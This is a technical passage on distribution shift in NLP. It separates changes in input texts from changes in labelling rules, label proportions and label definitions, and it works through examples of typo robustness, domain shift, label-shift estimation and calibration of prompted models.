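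The most useful missing experiment would compare models trained on random splits, for which LENS reports distances but no loss rates. It would show how often the judge picks a winner when nothing has shifted. Researchers could also have one model write new answers to all the prompts, so that only the prompts changed. Using a single model will matter more in future studies, since *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the latest WildChat release runs to July 2025 and adds answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o1, among others.

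### When the labelling rule changes

WildChat illustrates an objection to measuring shifts by distance. MAUVE and the other measures in LENS compare only the prompts, so they would give the same score whether or not the right answers had changed. The theoretical guarantee avoids this problem by using the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels.

A text distance can miss a change in whether a word is praise or criticism. The word "unpredictable" was equally common in film and car reviews, so a distance based on that word alone would be zero, yet the classifier lost 24 points of accuracy on the car reviews. A distance based on the full reviews would be large, but it would be just as large if "unpredictable" were still praise. Measuring agreement between models doesn't help either, because two classifiers that both treat the word as praise will still agree when it becomes a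 criticism.

Researchers can also measure changes in the labels if they label some of the new data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a fall in performance into parts by using inputs that are common in both datasets. It attributes the change in the model's loss on those shared inputs, when the new labels replace the old, to the labelling rule, and the rest to inputs that are more common in one dataset than the other. This method would attribute all 24 points lost on the car reviews to the labels, and all 3 points lost when the word only went out of fashion to the inputs.

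Two collections of full reviews, however, may have no shared inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that earlier definitions of a labelling-rule shift fail in this situation, because they depend on how people would have labelled texts that never occurred in the old data. Their solution is to match old examples with similar new ones, using the cheapest overall way to turn one collection into the other. The input shift, S_X, is the cost of the matching. The labelling-rule shift, S_Y|X, is the average difference between the labels of matched examples. Together they limit the error on the new data:

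new error ≤ old error + a · S_X + b · S_Y|X

The constants a and b depend on how much a small change in the input or label can change the loss. Researchers can estimate both shifts from labelled samples, so this approach measures the probability scheme's types rather than replacing them.

Chen and Xia tested the method on enzymes and images. Text may be harder because a few small edits can change the correct label, as when Gardner and colleagues turned a negative film review positive. If the method matched the original review with the edited one, it would count the difference in labels as a shift in the labelling rule, although any reader would label both reviews by the same rule.

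## When the text changes, does the right answer stay the same?

A model's accuracy can fall because the new texts are unfamiliar, or because people now judge the texts by a different rule. In most robustness tests, researchers assume that only the texts have changed and that each text keeps its right answer, so they count a lower score as the model's failure. If that assumption is wrong, the model may be giving answers that were right when it learned them.

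### Why tests assume a fixed answer

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* defines robustness tests in general terms. A model f learns from one distribution, and researchers test it on examples (x′, y′) from another. Its robust accuracy is how often f(x′) = y′. To calculate this, researchers need the right answer y′ for every new text x′. The easiest way to get it is to edit an existing text slightly and keep the old label, so that y′ = y. A program can then produce thousands of test examples without any annotators. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested BERT and similar models on texts with altered characters and words, and argued that researchers should routinely run such tests alongside ordinary benchmarks.

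Edits don't always preserve the label. The survey cites a study of existing editing methods in which, for a significant portion of the edited examples, the right answer had changed or human raters disagreed about it. An edit can also preserve the label without preserving the meaning. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage changes its meaning but not the answer to a question about the passage.

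Researchers who collect texts from a new source usually collect labels for them too, so they can calculate a model's score without assuming that the labeling rule stayed the same. They still need that assumption to interpret the score. If the new annotators followed a different rule, a low score would be weak evidence that the model handles the new texts badly.

Michel distinguishes between local and global shifts. A shift is local if someone could produce the new texts by altering the old ones one at a time, as with typos. It is global if the whole source is different, as when a system trained on news has to translate social media comments. Michel admits that the boundary is loose, because there is always some mathematical way to turn one distribution into another. The distinction still matters in practice, because after a local shift a person can compare each new text with its original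 to check whether the answer is still right, while after a global shift there are no originals to compare.

Global shifts often include local ones. Michel helped to build MTNT, a set of Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese with professional translations. The comments contain typos, but also slang, abbreviations, disguised swear words and erratic capitals, which scrambling letters in news articles can't reproduce. The translators worked from the noisy comments, so MTNT doesn't rely on labels carried over from an earlier version of the text.

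### Spelling mistakes

The assumption that the right answer stays the same is most plausible for misspelt words, because a reader can usually tell which word the writer meant. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added mistakes to the transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech and had several systems translate them into English. They kept the original English translations as the reference answers.

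Some of the mistakes were real, and the researchers gathered them from Wikipedia edits and the writing of language learners. They had a real mistake for about 40% of the words in the German test set. They also made artificial mistakes by replacing a letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapping two letters inside each word of four letters or more, or shuffling all the letters of every word. These are the BLEU scores for German.

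| System | Clean text | Real mistakes | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Real mistakes did less damage than artificial ones, but they also affected fewer words. To check that people could still understand scrambled text, Belinkov and Bisk gave a German speaker a passage in which most words had their inner letters out of order. The speaker translated it without trouble. One reader and one passage are weak evidence, and they don't cover the random-order condition, where the first and last letters move too. Poor translations in that condition may be partly due to the text being too scrambled for people to understand.

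Correcting the spelling before translation helped only a little. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German text, 18.6 on text with real mistakes, and 25.0 after Google's spelling checker had corrected them. For Czech, the checker lowered the score slightly. Training on mistakes worked better, but mainly when they resembled those in the test text. A French system's score on real mistakes rose from 12.6 to 27.5 after training on real mistakes, but only to 13.2 after training on keyboard slips. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), however, found that training on artificial mistakes helped significantly when the test text had many real ones.

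Later translation systems handle noisy text far better, although their developers did little to make them robust. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared small models trained on one language pair (OPUS) with larger multilingual and general-purpose models. They scored translations at ten levels of noise with COMET, a learned quality metric, and fitted a line to estimate how many points each model would lose if every word contained a mistake. The results for German into English were as follows:

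| Model | COMET on clean text | Points lost, swapped letters | Points lost, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.2 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Tower | 89.6 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

The models performed almost equally well on clean text, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the difference. Size and multilingual training don't fully explain this gap, because swapped letters affected two multilingual models of similar size (1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters) very differently. One of them did almost as badly as OPUS.

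Newer models still lose accuracy when the task requires reasoning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a mistake in 10% of the words in four benchmarks covering reading comprehension, everyday physics, likely continuations of a text, and school maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
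|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning before the answer | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

Reasoning at length made GPT-5.4 more fragile. In tests on smaller models, adding filler such as "um" had almost no effect, which suggests that the damage comes from the broken words rather than the longer prompt.

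Some of this damage, however, may not be a failure of robustness. If a swap turns "48 eggs" into "84 eggs", the correct answer changes but the answer key does not, so a model that correctly solves the problem as written is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that a corrupted number is still a valid number, so a model can't detect the mistake from the text. They found that, on maths problems four open models had solved in their clean form, the models got 77% wrong when swapped characters hit a number, compared with 33% when they hit only words.

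Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided changing the answers by leaving all numbers alone, whether in digits or in words. They tested 18 open models with a program that imitates real typing on the keyboards of 12 languages. Accuracy on natural language inference barely changed for some models when 10% of the words had typos. Maths scores fell even with the numbers intact. One Gemma model scored 53.8 with typos in 10% of the words and 38.8 with typos in 70%. So models do have trouble with misspelt problems whose answers haven't changed, but a test that also corrupts the numbers will exaggerate that trouble.

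### New products and later dates

When the domain changes, researchers cannot compare each text with an original version. They have often studied domain changes with the Amazon corpus that Blitzer and colleagues collected in 2007. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the corpus as containing reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews in each category. A typical experiment trains a model on 1,600 reviews from one category, uses the other 400 to adjust it, and tests it on all 2,000 from another.

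Half of the reviews in every category are positive, so the proportion of labels can't shift between categories. That makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic, since customers are unlikely to be equally happy with books and blenders. The design doesn't prevent the labelling rule from changing, however. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, note that many sentiment words are positive in some domains and negative in others, and propose a way to find those words and correct their sentiment for a new domain.

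Whether the right answer changes depends largely on the length of the review. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is negative for software but positive for mascara. Long reviews usually mention the product, so moving between products mostly shifts only the input. For very short reviews, the labelling rule can change too, unless the developer adds the product category to the input.

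Time can change both the text and the right answer. New products and events bring new words, which is an input shift. Michel notes that existing words also change meaning, and that the internet has sped this up. Facts change too, so the same question, such as "Who is the prime minister?", can have different right answers in different years. Adding the date to the question gives it a stable answer, although the model still has to know who held office.

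Studies of change over time rarely separate input changes from output changes. In the WildChat experiments, for example, the prompts and the models that wrote the reference answers both changed from month to month. One remedy Michel mentions is to keep training a language model on new text as it arrives. This teaches the model new words and new uses of old ones, but it won't necessarily correct a classifier trained on outdated labels, because the new text is unlabeled.

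### Different communities

People in different communities use different words, and sometimes use the same words in different ways. Michel mentions a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them" because of a difference in dialect. Other speakers of that dialect would have understood the writer, so this was an input shift that the system handled badly.

This question is harder to answer for toxicity. Michel's example is "queer", a long-standing insult that some of the people it refers to have reclaimed. The same sentence can be abusive or friendly depending on who wrote it, so even human annotators may find it hard to decide without information about the writer.

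This can change the labelling rule even if nobody changes their mind. Michel describes a type called sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of several groups and only the size of each group changes:

p(x, y) = Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) becomes q(x, y) = Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y)

Suppose a certain short comment is abusive 10% of the time when it comes from members of the group it refers to and 90% of the time when it comes from others. On a general website, members write 20% of these comments, so 74% are abusive (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90). On the group's own forum, members write 80% of them, so only 26% are abusive. If a model's input is only the text, the probability that the comment is toxic, p(y|x), falls from 74% to 26% between the two sites, and the best answer changes from "toxic" to "not toxic". If the input also included whether the writer was a member, p(y|x) would be the same on both sites,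 and the move would be a covariate shift.

Tests built on CivilComments concern the groups mentioned in a comment's text, not the group its writer belongs to. A model that labels a harmless comment toxic because the comment mentions a religion has probably learned a shortcut. As long as the same annotators follow the same instructions for all the comments, the test can reveal this shortcut while the labelling rule stays the same. It can't show how the model would do in a community where the same words have different meanings.

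The people who label the data can also come from different communities. Michel gives the example of professional translators who follow slightly different conventions, perhaps because of their training. A new team of translators could then lower a system's score even if the texts and their authors stayed the same. Annotators within a single team also disagree, which makes it harder to identify the original rule.

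### How to separate the two effects

The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, requires some labelled examples from the new source, but fewer than it would take to train a new model. It compares four average losses:

1. L₁ is the loss on the old data.
2. L₂ is the loss on inputs that are common in both datasets, with labels that follow the old rule.
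3. L₃ is the loss on those same inputs, with labels that follow the new rule.
4. L₄ is the loss on the new data.

The total change is then the sum of three steps:

L₄ − L₁ = (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + (L₄ − L₃)

Only the inputs change between L₁ and L₂. This step is large if the model already did badly on the old inputs that remain common. Only the labelling rule changes between L₂ and L₃. The inputs change again between L₃ and L₄, and this step is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

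The developer can measure L₁ and L₄ directly. For L₂ and L₃, they need a set of inputs that both datasets share. Cai and colleagues give each input x a probability proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p is the old distribution and q the new one. This is small whenever x is rare in either dataset. Nobody has to calculate p and q. Instead, the developer trains a second classifier to guess which dataset an input came from. Let π(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is new, when the two datasets are the same size. The developer gives each old example a weight of π(x) and each new example a weight of 1 − π(x). After weighting, both datasets have the same mix of inputs, and any remaining difference in loss comes from the labels.

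A classifier calls a review positive if it contains "unpredictable" and negative otherwise. Of the old film reviews, 40% contain the word, and 80% of those are positive. Suppose that only 10% of the new car reviews contain it, and only 20% of those are positive. Of the reviews without the word, 30% are positive in both datasets.

| | Reviews with the word | Error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
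| L₁: old reviews | 40% | 26.0% | |
| L₂: shared mix, old rule | 18% | 28.2% | +2.2 |
| L₃: shared mix, new rule | 18% | 39.1% | +10.9 |
| L₄: new reviews | 10% | 35.0% | −4.1 |

The error rate rose by nine percentage points in total. The change in the rule added 10.9 points, but the new reviews use the troublesome word less often, which offset part of that increase.

These numbers depend on the choice of shared inputs. The effect of the new rule would be 24 points if measured on the old mix of reviews and 6 points if measured on the new mix. Cai and colleagues also note that the division between the two input steps can be somewhat arbitrary. Their qualitative conclusions changed little when they tried other definitions of the shared inputs, so the method is more reliable for identifying the main cause than for giving an exact figure.

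Researchers tested the method on census data, where they could create shifts with known causes. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, and it was right 70% of the time there but 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. The method correctly attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in the rule linking inputs to answers. Once they added education to the inputs, the model trained in West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland. This is the same remedy as adding the product category to a review.

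In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The method attributed the loss to inputs missing from the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included some older people but too many young ones, more of the loss came from the step between L₁ and L₂. Giving more weight to the older people raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

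The method is harder to use on text. Full reviews of films and cars overlap so little that nearly all the weights would be close to zero, and the comparison would depend on a few unusual reviews. The developer can replace the text with a model's internal representation of it, which may overlap more, but the results then apply to that representation, not to the text.

Cai and colleagues trained models to recognise land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards, which also came from a different mix of regions. For an ordinary model, most of the drop in performance came from changes in the inputs, as the model represented them. They then used adversarial learning to train a second model whose representations of old and new images would be hard to tell apart. The drop due to changed inputs shrank, but the drop due to changes in the rule linking images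 to labels grew, and the model did no better overall. The training had probably removed details needed to label the new images correctly. A text model that learned to ignore whether a review was about a film or a car could fail in the same way, because it would lack the information needed to classify "unpredictable" as praise or criticism.

### How often does the rule change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked for changes in the rule linking inputs to outputs, p(y|x), in five tabular datasets. They tested 86,000 model configurations on shifts between places, periods and groups of people, and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common shift. In 80% of the 169 dataset pairs where performance fell significantly, they attributed the drop mainly to these changes. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original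 data and accuracy on the new data also broke down when p(y|x) changed a lot. They argue that existing benchmarks implicitly concentrate on covariate shift, and that findings about which methods work may not hold when p(y|x) changes.

The 80% figure covers only cases where a model did significantly worse. It excludes input changes that did little harm, so it doesn't mean that 80% of all shifts are changes in the rule.

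The figure also doesn't apply directly to text. A census table has a limited number of columns and leaves out many things that affect a person's employment. When those things differ between two states, p(y|x) changes. A long review usually contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, so its label should be more stable. Short comments are more like rows in a table, because their meaning depends on who wrote them, when, and in reply to what. I therefore expect changes in p(y|x) to matter more for toxicity than for product reviews, but Liu and colleagues' data can't confirm this.

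### Detectors of AI-written text

How well a program detects AI-written text can depend heavily on what changes between training and testing. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on MAGE, a benchmark of texts in ten domains written by people and 27 language models. They measured how many machine-written texts it caught when the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts. To test the effect of topic alone, they trained it on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, keeping the language models the same. They also tested the MAGE-trained detector on four other benchmarks.

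| Test data | Machine-written texts caught |
|---|---|
| MAGE, familiar domains | 80.1% |
| MAGE, unfamiliar domain (average of ten) | 58.8% |
| IntelLabs, peer reviews | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE, five domains | 24.2% |
| FAID, academic writing | 3.8% |
| HC3, answers from people and ChatGPT | 89.6% |

A new topic lowered the detector's performance moderately on average, though the rate ranged from 27.4% to 86.6% across domains. A new benchmark usually lowered performance more, since it changed both the topics and the language models. But the detector did better on HC3 than on MAGE itself, perhaps because HC3 contains early ChatGPT answers that are easy to recognise. We therefore can't predict the loss just from knowing that the benchmark has changed.

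The right answers may have changed too. Whether a person or a machine wrote a text doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion. But either could have written a short, ordinary sentence, and the chance that a machine did rises as language models become more common and more fluent. The benchmarks also define the boundary between human and machine-written text differently. FAID includes texts that people and models wrote together, and MIRAGE's training data include texts that GPT-3.5 had polished. If a test counts these as machine-written, both the texts and the labelling rule are new to a detector that learned to separate wholly human from wholly machine-written text.

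The detector was often highly confident when it was wrong. On unfamiliar MAGE domains, it put the probability of machine authorship at 95% or more for 60.4% of the human texts. The catch rates in the table require a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of these texts, and a developer could not set that threshold without labelled texts from the new domain. Shen and colleagues found that adapting the detector to ten labelled examples of each class raised the average catch rate from 58.8% to 62.5%, and combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69.0%. These gains don't show whether the detector failed because the texts were unfamiliar or because the rule had changed, since labelled examples can correct for both.

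## What counts as a change in the outputs?

A developer who says that "the outputs have changed" could mean that complaints have become more common, that the client wants new categories, that some customers' requests fit no category, or that the client has redefined an existing category. These problems have little in common mathematically. Adjusting for more frequent complaints needs only a short calculation on unlabelled texts, while a redefined category may require people to label the data again.

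### Estimating new label proportions

If only the label proportions have changed, a developer can often estimate the new ones without labelling anything. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the model diagnoses it in about the same share of patients. Then in January it diagnoses pneumonia in 5%. The true share is probably not exactly 5%, because the model makes mistakes. Black-box shift estimation corrects for those mistakes using only the model's predictions.

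The method assumes that p(x|y) has stayed the same. The model hasn't changed either, so it makes each kind of mistake as often as before within each class. If ŷ is the model's prediction, p the old distribution and q the new one, then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the true labels y. The developer measures p(ŷ|y) on labelled examples held back from training, and q(ŷ) by running the model on the new texts. That leaves only q(y), the new label proportions, to solve for.

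The classifier that looks for "unpredictable" flags 64% of positive film reviews and 16% of negative ones. After the bad year for films, it flags 25.6% of all reviews. If s is the new share of positive reviews, then 0.256 = 0.64s + 0.16(1 − s), so

s = (0.256 − 0.16) / (0.64 − 0.16) = 20%

With more classes, the developer needs a confusion matrix, C, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each true label. Lipton and colleagues solve Cw = μ, where μ lists the share of new texts that receive each prediction, and w lists how many times as common each class has become. Half of the original reviews were positive, so the equations here are

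0.32w₊ + 0.08w₋ = 0.256

0.18w₊ + 0.42w₋ = 0.744

The solution is w₊ = 0.4 and w₋ = 1.6. The developer can retrain the classifier with these weights on the old examples, or use them to adjust its probabilities directly. A review with the word used to have an 80% chance of being positive. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.4 and 0.2 by 1.6 gives 0.32 both times, so the chance is now 50%. For a review without the word, the chance falls from 30% to about 10%. Both figures match the true shares after the bad year. The correction doesn't improve this classifier's accuracy, because a review with the word is now equally likely to be positive or negative, but it shows the developer that the "positive" label is unreliable.

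Besides a stable p(x|y), the method has two requirements. Every class in the new data must have occurred in the training data, because w divides its new share by its old one. The predictions must also distinguish the classes. A classifier that flagged 40% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones would flag 40% of any mix. An inaccurate classifier can still work, but the closer its two rates are, the more it magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 new reviews, the standard error of our estimate is about 3 percentage points. If the classifier flagged 30% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones, the standard error would be about 28 points.

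If only 10% of new reviews contained the word, the formula would put the positive share at −12.5%, which is impossible. In a small sample, this could be chance, and Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero because a negative weight would train the model to make mistakes. In a large sample, a negative share means that p(x|y) has changed. But the formula can also give a plausible wrong answer, as when it put the positive share of the car reviews at half instead of 26%. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the old examples and seeing whether their features then resemble those of the new ones. Full car reviews would fail this check, because no reweighting of film reviews would make "gearbox" a common word.

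Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first to try, even when its main assumption doesn't hold. The car reviews suggest more caution, and Lipton and colleagues ran their own experiments on images with simulated shifts. Tests of this shift are scarce in some areas. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on choosing which examples to label for testing, and none of them covered it.

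### When a prompted model favours a label

A prompted model may have no labelled training set for the task, and so no old label proportions to correct. Its predictions can still be skewed towards some labels for reasons unrelated to the text. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a tendency to predict the label that appears most often or last among the examples in the prompt. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the length of a label's name also affects predictions.

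The choice of label words can matter even more. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters a few labelled film-review sentences and asked them to label 200 more, half of them positive. They then replaced "positive" and "negative" with other pairs of words, such as "kind" and "cruel". The table shows how often three of the models chose the first word of the pair after eight examples that alternated between the two labels.

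| Label words | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 | iLLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% | 50% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% | 48% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% | 48% |
| quiet / loud | 100% | 85% | 55% |

Llama-3 could do the task when the labels were "strong" and "weak", but when "kind" was one of the labels, it gave that answer for almost every review. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, all five models always answered "circle". Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this problem, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced two-label test, the same as random guessing.

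Calibration methods try to subtract a model's preference for one label. They start from the log-odds, log(P(w₊|x) / P(w₋|x)), which are above zero when the model prefers the label word w₊ to w₋ for text x. Contextual calibration gives the model a text with no content, such as "N/A", and subtracts the resulting log-odds. Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds over a batch of real texts. Guo and Yuan tried both in 45 conditions where a model had collapsed onto one label. Batch calibration rebalanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36, while contextual calibration repaired only 16.

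In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found that 12 open models preferred some answer labels over others. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, never gave the answer that stood for "contradiction" on inference questions. The paper's method, also called RBCorr, takes each answer's log-probability and subtracts that answer's average over 100 questions, chosen so that every answer is correct equally often.

| Questions | Accuracy before (%) | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
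|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, reading comprehension | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI, inference | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MultiNLI, inference | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

A correction worked out for one setting kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format, and in 22% of transfers to another dataset. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually had weaker preferences, so the largest gains in the table may not apply to the best current models.

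Both studies used test sets in which every answer was equally common, which suits batch calibration. In a bad year for films, the average log-odds fall because there are more negative reviews, and batch calibration would subtract that change too. Suppose a model gives clearly positive reviews log-odds of +3 and clearly negative ones −3, and 80% are negative. The average is −1.8, so the method adds 1.8 to every review. A doubtful review at −1 moves to +0.8 and becomes "positive", even though positive reviews have become rarer. The outputs alone can't show whether the model favours "negative" or the reviews have become worse. RBCorr avoids this confusion by using a balanced set of questions, but choosing that set requires knowing the answers.

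Another solution is to measure the model's preference before the shift. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option its user lists. They averaged its predictions on unlabelled texts from the old distribution and called the result its "implicit prior". They then used it in place of the training proportions in expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the new proportions and adjusting the predictions to fit them. In the film example, the estimate starts at 50% positive reviews, falls to 43% after the first round and 37% after the second, and approaches the correct 20% in later rounds.

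The experiments simulated shifts by resampling labelled test sets, and measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate and offensive speech, expectation-maximization (EM) lowered Jev's calibration error under shift from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Recalibrating Jev with about 1,900 labelled posts before applying EM lowered the error to 7.1. Jev's error was already 27.9 points before the shift. On average, a moderate shift increased Jev's error by at most one point more than it increased the error of DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned for each task.

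Starting from the true old proportions made the error worse on HateXplain and on a financial news dataset. The likely reason is that 31% of the HateXplain posts were hate speech, but Jev and two similar models labeled 44 to 58% of them as hate speech. A procedure that compares those predictions with the true 31% will count the model's usual overprediction as an increase in hate speech. Contextual calibration, which also needs no labels, lowered the F1 scores of all the prompted models by 8 to 27 points on the same two datasets.

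### New entity types

If a named entity recogniser was trained to mark people and places and now has to mark diseases, reweighting can't help, because the training data has no disease labels to reweight. The model needs information about what the new type means, which may come from a few labelled examples, a description, or similar types in its training data.

Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, measured how much it helps to train on types similar to those in the test. They trained the same kind of recogniser on five large, automatically labelled datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks about films, restaurants, politics, science and other subjects. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of names the model found with the share of its answers that were right. They also gave each training set a familiarity score. For each test type, they ranked the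 training mentions by how similar their type's name was to the test type's name, took the top 1,000, and averaged the similarities, giving the kth mention a weight of 1/k. If many training mentions are labelled "human", the test type "person" will have high familiarity.

| Training data | Entity types | Mentions per sentence | Familiarity | F1 on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 500 | 2.6 | 0.563 | 28.7 |
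| LitSet | 242,900 | 0.8 | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | 192,100 | 4.5 | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| PileNER | 12,600 | 20.5 | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| AskNews | 12,600 | 20.2 | 0.899 | 58.5 |

The number of entity types predicted performance poorly, since LitSet had the most types and came second to last. Familiarity predicted it better, but the datasets also differ in their texts and in how thoroughly they mark names, so similar labels may not explain the whole gap. Across individual entity types, the correlation between familiarity and F1 was only 0.30 to 0.52.

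In some cases, more than 80% of the entity types in supposedly zero-shot benchmarks were also in the training data. Golde and colleagues conclude that published scores overstate how well named entity recognisers handle new types. A developer who needs to find mentions of a rare kind of laboratory equipment in text can expect worse results than the benchmarks suggest.

Language models made it possible to describe a type in the prompt, but early ones used the descriptions badly. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, report that GPT-3.5 scored only about 20 F1 on music or politics even when the prompt included the annotation guidelines. They suggest this is partly because what a model has already learned about a label such as "person" can override the definition in the prompt. They fine-tuned a model to follow guidelines, and sometimes replaced the names of the types with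 placeholders such as "LABEL_1" so that it had to rely on the definitions. The model outperformed earlier systems on new types, and the detailed guidelines were key to that. But the guidelines made no difference on the datasets it was trained on (the average score was 73.0 with them and 73.3 without), presumably because the model could learn those definitions from the labelled examples.

Descriptions have since become a practical alternative to labelled data in other tasks. Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant with 150 possible intents, such as booking a flight. Jev received only a name and a one-sentence description for each option. DeBERTa, trained on 100 labelled requests that covered 100 of the intents, scored 76 points lower. When trained on all 14,939 examples, DeBERTa did about as well as Jev.

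The wording of the descriptions can still cause problems. *DE-NER* (2026) reports that small changes to an instruction can make entity recognition unstable. *SAM-NER* (2026) adds that new types can become ambiguous when a model reasons directly from their definitions.

### Requests that fit no class

Describing the classes works only for classes that somebody has thought of. CLINC150 also includes requests that match none of its 150 intents, and the right response to these is to abstain. Iqbal and colleagues left these requests out and gave Jev 18 or 19 options at a time, always including the correct intent. Jev's F1 score of 97.8 therefore does not measure whether it would abstain when every option was wrong.

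A confidence detector could help by abstaining when no class has a high probability. But the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, so a chatbot with only flight and weather classes may assign "play some jazz at the airport" a high probability of being about flights, because it is even less like a question about the weather.

High confidence isn't always reliable for familiar classes either. On HateXplain, Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the posts, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. A threshold that sends low-confidence cases to a person would miss many mistakes. Adding unfamiliar classes would probably make this worse, though the experiment didn't test that.

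A developer can offer a prompted model the option "none of these", but examples in the prompt may make it less likely to abstain. One of the models that Guo and Yuan tested sometimes answered "neutral" when the only labels were a pair such as "positive" and "negative". It did so less often when the prompt included more examples. A developer would want this only if every text belongs to one of the two classes.

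An unknown class also distorts the estimate of label proportions. Suppose that 20% of new film reviews are positive, 60% are negative, and 20% are mixed, a class that was absent from training. If half of the mixed reviews contain "unpredictable", the classifier flags 32.4% of all reviews (0.128 + 0.096 + 0.100). Black-box shift estimation then puts the positive share at 34% instead of 20%, with no sign of an error in the calculation. EM can't recover a missing class either, because it multiplies the model's probabilities, and a class the model lacks has a probability of zero.

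### New definitions for old labels

Sometimes the list of labels stays the same but their definitions change. Two standard sets of news text, ACE05 and CoNLL-2003, both have a label for people, but Sainz and colleagues point out that ACE05 counts pronouns as people and CoNLL-2003 doesn't. In "She moved to Oslo", it is therefore correct to label "She" as a person under ACE05's guidelines and to leave it unlabeled under CoNLL-2003's.

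ACE05 and CoNLL are separate collections, but the same conflict would arise if a client relabelled its old CoNLL-style data under the ACE05 rule, which also counts pronouns. Suppose the texts contain 60 personal names and 40 pronouns that refer to people. A model that follows the old rule perfectly marks all 60 names and no pronouns. Under the new rule, everything it marks is still correct, but it has found only 60% of the mentions, so its F1 falls from 100 to 75. Making the model more robust to unfamiliar wording wouldn't help, because the wording hasn't changed.

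How much work it takes to update the labels depends on what changed. A program could find most of the pronouns from a short list, and a person could check the unclear cases. Some guidelines also exclude fictional characters. Applying that rule to old data would take more work, because someone would have to know or look up which names are fictional.

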